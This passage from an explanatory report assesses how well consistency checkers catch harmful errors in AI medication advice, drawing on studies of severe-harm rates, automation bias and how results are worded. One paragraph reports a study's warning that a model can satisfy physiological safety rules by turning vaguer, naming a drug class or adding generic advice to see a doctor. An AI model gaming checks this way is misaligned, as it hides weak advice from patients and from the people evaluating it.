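| Omissions | Advice to take ibuprofen that never mentions warfarin | Someone who knows what the answer should contain |

Invariants can detect only mistakes that leave a visible conflict in the answer. Whether a mistake does so can depend on how much working the answer shows. *From Scores to Steps* (2025) lists common errors in medical calculations, including forgotten unit conversions, which can leave such a conflict, and unsuitable formulas, which may not.

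*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) gives an idea of how common the second and third kinds are. It classed 14% of an AI system's failures, in 25 patients, as sensible reasoning from wrong facts. In 11 of those patients, the system applied a threshold that contradicted UK guidelines. The system also misidentified Monomil XL, a brand of the angina drug isosorbide mononitrate, variously as containing clopidogrel, as a calcium channel blocker and as an opioid. Looking the brand up in a drug database would have corrected all three errors, but most of the system's failures were errors of reasoning, which a database can't fix.

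### How often AI advice could cause severe harm

*First, do NOHARM* (2025), updated in 2026 with newer models, measured how often AI advice could seriously harm a patient if followed to the letter. The researchers started with 4,356 electronic consultations in which primary care doctors at Stanford had asked specialists about real patients. They chose 100 cases from ten specialties and changed details to protect the patients' identities. They also wrote ten variants of each case, with changes that shouldn't affect the advice, for a total of 1,100 tasks.

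To detect omissions, the researchers needed a list of what a good answer should contain. Eight language models proposed 17,278 possible actions, good and bad, which the researchers merged into 4,249. Three physicians rated every action from 1 (taking it could cause severe harm) to 9 (leaving it out could cause severe harm). An error counted as severe only if all three physicians agreed.

A program compared each AI answer with the list. Its results matched physicians' judgments about as closely as the physicians' judgments matched each other (kappa scores of 0.80 and 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement).

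The study covered 20 language models and four tools built for clinicians. Depending on the system, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases had the potential for severe harm. *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them* (Klaus and MacCarthy, 2026) reports that general-purpose models ranged from 8.9% for GPT-5.5 to 24.5% for Llama 4 Maverick. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Recommending nothing would have had a severe-harm rate of 37%, worse than every model.

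One case involved a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma who had reacted severely to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab. GPT-5.5 advised withholding the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised giving the dose, with other drugs beforehand, a slower infusion over 90 to 120 minutes, and monitoring every 15 minutes. Those numbers are compatible with one another, so the more dangerous answer would pass a consistency check.

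These rates don't transfer directly to patients' questions. The cases were hard enough for a doctor to consult a specialist, and the program often counted an action as omitted if the answer only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up. The study also wasn't designed to measure wrong numbers separately. The right drug at the wrong dose could get half credit as a partly covered recommendation, so some dosing errors may be among the omissions.

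Omissions vary between models, so a second model can sometimes supply what the first left out. *IatroBench* (2026) scores the harm from omissions from 0 to 4. In one scenario, GPT-5.2 scored 4, Llama 4 scored 2 and the other four models scored 1. *First, do NOHARM* found that review by a different model worked better than self-review, but combining models helped only if the final reviewer was strong.

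### No direct measurement yet

A short search of PubMed and recent preprints found no study that checked AI medical answers against pharmacokinetic constraints and counted the harmful errors caught.

Abdullah, Cambria and Živković (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Alignment for Physiologically-Safe Clinical Language Models*, came closest. They tested a model on invented clinical scenarios and checked its answers with a program containing rules about dangerous drug combinations and the body's safe limits, such as not raising a potassium level that is already high. When the program flagged an answer, the model could rewrite it up to three times. Physicians found physiologically impossible statements in 9.8% of the resulting answers, compared with 23.7% for a similarly trained model without the rules. The rate was 5.1% for a third model, which they trained with feedback from a physiological scoring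 system.

These results are encouraging, but they measure the errors that remained after rewriting or retraining, not the share that the rules detected. A model can also pass such rules by becoming vaguer. Abdullah and colleagues warn that it may learn to name a drug class instead of a particular drug, or to add general advice to see a doctor. They also say that one of the main causes of the remaining failures is missing information about how the body changes over time. Pharmacokinetic relations would add that kind of information.

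The paper reports critical errors in 0.4% of the final model's answers, which doesn't fit the study's design. The physicians rated 100 answers from each model, so one answer would be 1%. Three physicians rated each answer, but one of those 300 ratings would be 0.3%.

*DIASENTINEL* (2026), which describes a system for diabetes screening, tested its checks on planted errors. In one check, a language model judged whether a guideline supported a claim. It caught 16 of 20 unsupported claims and accepted all 20 supported ones. In three of the four misses, the model answered "uncertain" and the program counted that as a pass. Reporting those three as "unresolved" would have left only one false pass. The absence of false flags is weak evidence that the check rarely raises them, because a check that wrongly flags 14% of supported claims would still accept all 20 about 5% of the time.

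### What a flag and a pass would mean

There is no measured detection rate, so this example uses assumed numbers to show what to expect. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are seriously wrong, and 15 of those break an invariant. The checker also flags 2% of the 900 sound answers, mostly because it misreads them.

| | Flag | Pass | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seriously wrong | 15 | 85 | 100 |
| Sound | 18 | 882 | 900 |
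| Total | 33 | 967 | 1,000 |

Fifteen of the 33 flags (45%) are correct. Of the 967 answers that pass, 85 are seriously wrong, so a pass lowers the chance of a serious error only from 10% to 8.8%. The table counts unresolved answers as passes for simplicity.

The assumed 10% is close to the rate for GPT-5.5 in *First, do NOHARM*. The checker probably catches fewer than the assumed 15 of the 100 serious errors. If at least 80 of them are omissions, at least three quarters of the others would have to involve conflicting numbers for it to catch 15.

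Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Change | Flags that are right | Seriously wrong answers among passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 45% | 8.8% |
| The checker flags no sound answers | 100% | 8.6% |
| It flags 5% of sound answers | 25% | 9.0% |
| It catches 5% of serious errors | 22% | 9.7% |
| It catches 30% of serious errors | 63% | 7.4% |
| 2.9% of answers are seriously wrong | 18% | 2.5% |
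| 24.6% of answers are seriously wrong | 71% | 22.1% |

The rate of false flags strongly affects how likely a flagged answer is to contain a serious error, but it hardly changes the risk in an answer that passes. That risk depends mostly on how common serious errors were to begin with, and then on coverage. To halve it from 10% to 5%, the checker would have to catch about 54% of serious errors. If 80% of serious errors are omissions, even a perfect check of everything the answers contain would leave a risk of 8.2%.

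A language model that judges answers without fixed rules could have a much higher false-flag rate. In *PhysDox* (2026), models checked whether plans for measuring the body's signals were physically feasible, and wrongly flagged 20.85% of the valid plans on average. Giving them tools lowered this to 14.44%. If a checker flagged 14.44% of the sound answers in the example and still caught only 15 errors, about 10% of its flags would be right, no better than picking answers at random. A model that flags that many answers would probably catch more errors too, but readers would still face about 130 false flags per 1,000 answers.

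A checker can correctly flag an answer whose advice is sound. The answer may contain a real contradiction that would do no harm, such as a wrong peak time alongside the right dose.

### When silence reassures

A small reduction in risk would still be worth having if readers stayed as careful as before, but experiments with health professionals and medical students suggest they might not.

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, asked 120 medical students to prescribe for nine invented patients. Each list of medicines included one that was clearly dangerous for the patient. Sometimes the software warned about it, sometimes it missed it and warned about a safe medicine instead, and sometimes there was no checking software. The researchers told the students that the warnings were occasionally wrong and gave them a drug reference to check.

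| Software | Dangerous medicines missed | Safe medicines wrongly rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct warnings | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong warnings | 77.8% | 64.3% |

The software never labeled a prescription safe, so the lack of a warning alone may have reassured the students. If so, removing the word "pass" from a checker wouldn't solve the problem. But whenever the software missed the dangerous medicine, it also raised a false alarm, so some students may instead have stopped looking because they thought they had found the error.

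These figures give a rough estimate of the coverage a checker needs. If it catches 15% of errors, and people respond to its warnings, and to their absence, as these students did, they would miss 0.15 × 8.3% + 0.85 × 77.8%, or about 67% of errors, compared with 49% without it. The checker would have to catch more than about 41% of errors to reduce the number people miss.

Lay readers have less vigilance to lose. In the study by Shekar and colleagues, participants called 87% of the inaccurate AI answers valid. If a checker caught 15% of wrong answers but made people accept every one that passed, they would accept about 86% overall, assuming they heeded flags as well as the students did. The checker could do the most harm to people who would otherwise have read the label or called a pharmacist.

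Experience reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were always right, to build trust. When later ones were wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Similarly, if a consistency checker's flags are nearly always right, users may come to trust its passes too, although a pass is much weaker evidence than a flag.

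A model that makes mistakes can still be useful overall. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), help from a model raised the accuracy of 46 physicians from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when the model was wrong, physicians who had first answered correctly kept their answer only 64.6% of the time.

It is less clear how far this applies to people using chatbots at home. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) notes that the earlier research it reviews didn't directly test whether trust makes people check less in everyday chatbot use. Checking is easier at home than in many workplaces, and some people may do it out of habit. But in *The Decision to Verify* (2026), many participants still relied too much on the chatbot, even though 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool. Some used the chatbot to check its own answer.

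### How to word the results

A general warning isn't enough. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), an experiment with 500 people, telling participants about the risks lowered their trust in AI health information but didn't make them more confident about when to rely on it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, distinguishes cues that make checking easier from cues that make an answer look more authoritative. Showing the two conflicting sentences side by side makes checking easier, while a green tick makes the answer look more authoritative.

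*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) supports showing the source text. People judged AI answers faster, and no less accurately, when they saw relevant passages from the source or an explanation by a language model. But the explanations made them rely more on answers that combined several pieces of information. A checker should therefore quote the answer and the label rather than write a persuasive summary.

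| Result | Wording to avoid | Better wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flag | "This advice is false" | "For this liquid, 12 mL contains 240 mg, but the answer says 120 mg. One of these numbers is wrong. Ask a pharmacist before giving any." |
| Pass | "Verified" | "The dose, volume and daily total agree. This doesn't show that the dose is right for your child or that the answer includes every important warning." |
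| Unresolved | "No problems found" | "The volume can't be checked because the answer doesn't give the strength of the liquid. Look for it on the bottle." |

The reminder in the second row matters most when the answer agrees with what the reader already believes. *What's the Difference?* recommends telling people that AI advice doesn't replace professional care, especially before confidently confirming their first guess, and asking them why that guess might be wrong. No trial has tested any of the wordings in the table.

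### The missing experiment

A good experiment would first measure what the checker catches, then whether it helps people.

The first part needs real questions about medicines and answers from several current chatbots, with whatever errors those answers naturally contain. Planted errors are also useful because researchers can create equal numbers of all four kinds, for example by changing one dose or deleting one warning. But planted errors can't show how common each kind is. *DIASENTINEL* acknowledges this limit in its own test.

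Estimating the share of naturally occurring errors that the checker catches requires a large sample. If 100 of 1,000 answers are seriously wrong and the checker catches 15 of them, the 95% confidence interval for that share is about 9% to 23%. With 4,000 answers and the same rates, the interval narrows to about 12% to 19%.

Three experts, including pharmacists, should label each answer without seeing the checker's result. Before reading any answers, they should write down what a safe answer to each question must contain, or they may not notice what the chatbot left out. They should also record their disagreements.

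Expert labels are expensive, and *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) proposes using a jury of language models instead. The safety of that substitution depends on the task. In *First, do NOHARM*, a program did well at matching answers to a list that physicians had already rated. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), an automated verifier had to find false claims itself, and only 44.7% to 50.6% of its alarms identified real errors. Counting every alarm as a real error would have roughly doubled the number of errors it appeared to catch.

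The researchers should run the rules twice, once on the numbers a program extracted and once on the same numbers after a person has corrected them. The difference would show how many false flags and missed errors come from extraction mistakes. The difference could be large, since Xie and Du found mistakes in about a fifth of their translated guideline rules.

In the second part, lay participants would see some of these answers and decide whether to follow the advice, look it up or ask a pharmacist. The researchers would assign them at random to one of three groups:

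1. The answer alone.
2. The answer with a fixed reminder to ask a pharmacist.
3. The answer with the checker's result.

The second group tests whether a simple reminder works as well as the checker. In the third group, missed errors and false flags should occur in separate answers, to avoid the problem in the study by Lyell and colleagues. Each group would need about 590 independent judgements to give an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 87% to 92% in the acceptance of wrong answers.

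The results should list flags, passes and unresolved answers separately for each kind of error. An overall detection rate of 15% could come from a checker that catches every numerical conflict or from one that catches a few of them and some dangerous doses, and they would need different improvements.

The evaluation should count people's time as well as the cost per answer. Suppose the checker costs 1 cent per answer and every flag leads to a five-minute call to a pharmacist. For the 1,000 answers in the example, the checker would cost $10, and the 33 calls would take 165 minutes, or 11 minutes for each serious error caught.

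### What to do after each result

**After a flag**, the reader should delay acting on the new advice but continue any treatment a doctor has already prescribed. Rejecting an answer and doing nothing can also be dangerous, as the 37% score for recommending nothing suggests. Anyone with severe symptoms, or who may already have taken too much, should call the emergency services or a poison centre straight away instead of investigating the numbers. Otherwise, there are three steps:

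1. Settle which product and which patient the advice is about. In the ibuprofen answer, the parent should start with the bottle. Some infant drops contain 50 mg in 1.25 mL, and 12 mL of those would contain 480 mg, four times the intended dose.
2. Look up the disputed number in the official label for that product. The US National Library of Medicine publishes labels on its DailyMed website, and the electronic medicines compendium does the same for many British medicines. Current US prescription labels usually give doses in section 2 and half-lives and peak times in section 12.3.
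3. Ask a pharmacist before acting, even if the label seems to settle the matter. A corrected number doesn't make the rest of the answer reliable.

Readers should be as careful with an answer that passes the checks as with one that was never checked. In the example, about one in 11 passing answers was still seriously wrong.

**After an unresolved check**, the missing fact should come from the package, the label or the patient's records, not from the chatbot.

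Looking for omissions is worthwhile after any of the three results. General-purpose models in *First, do NOHARM* performed best when the prompt asked for a complete plan, so a reader can ask the chatbot who shouldn't take the medicine, what it interacts with and which symptoms need urgent care. The reader can then compare the reply with the warnings on the label, which may include some the chatbot still left out.
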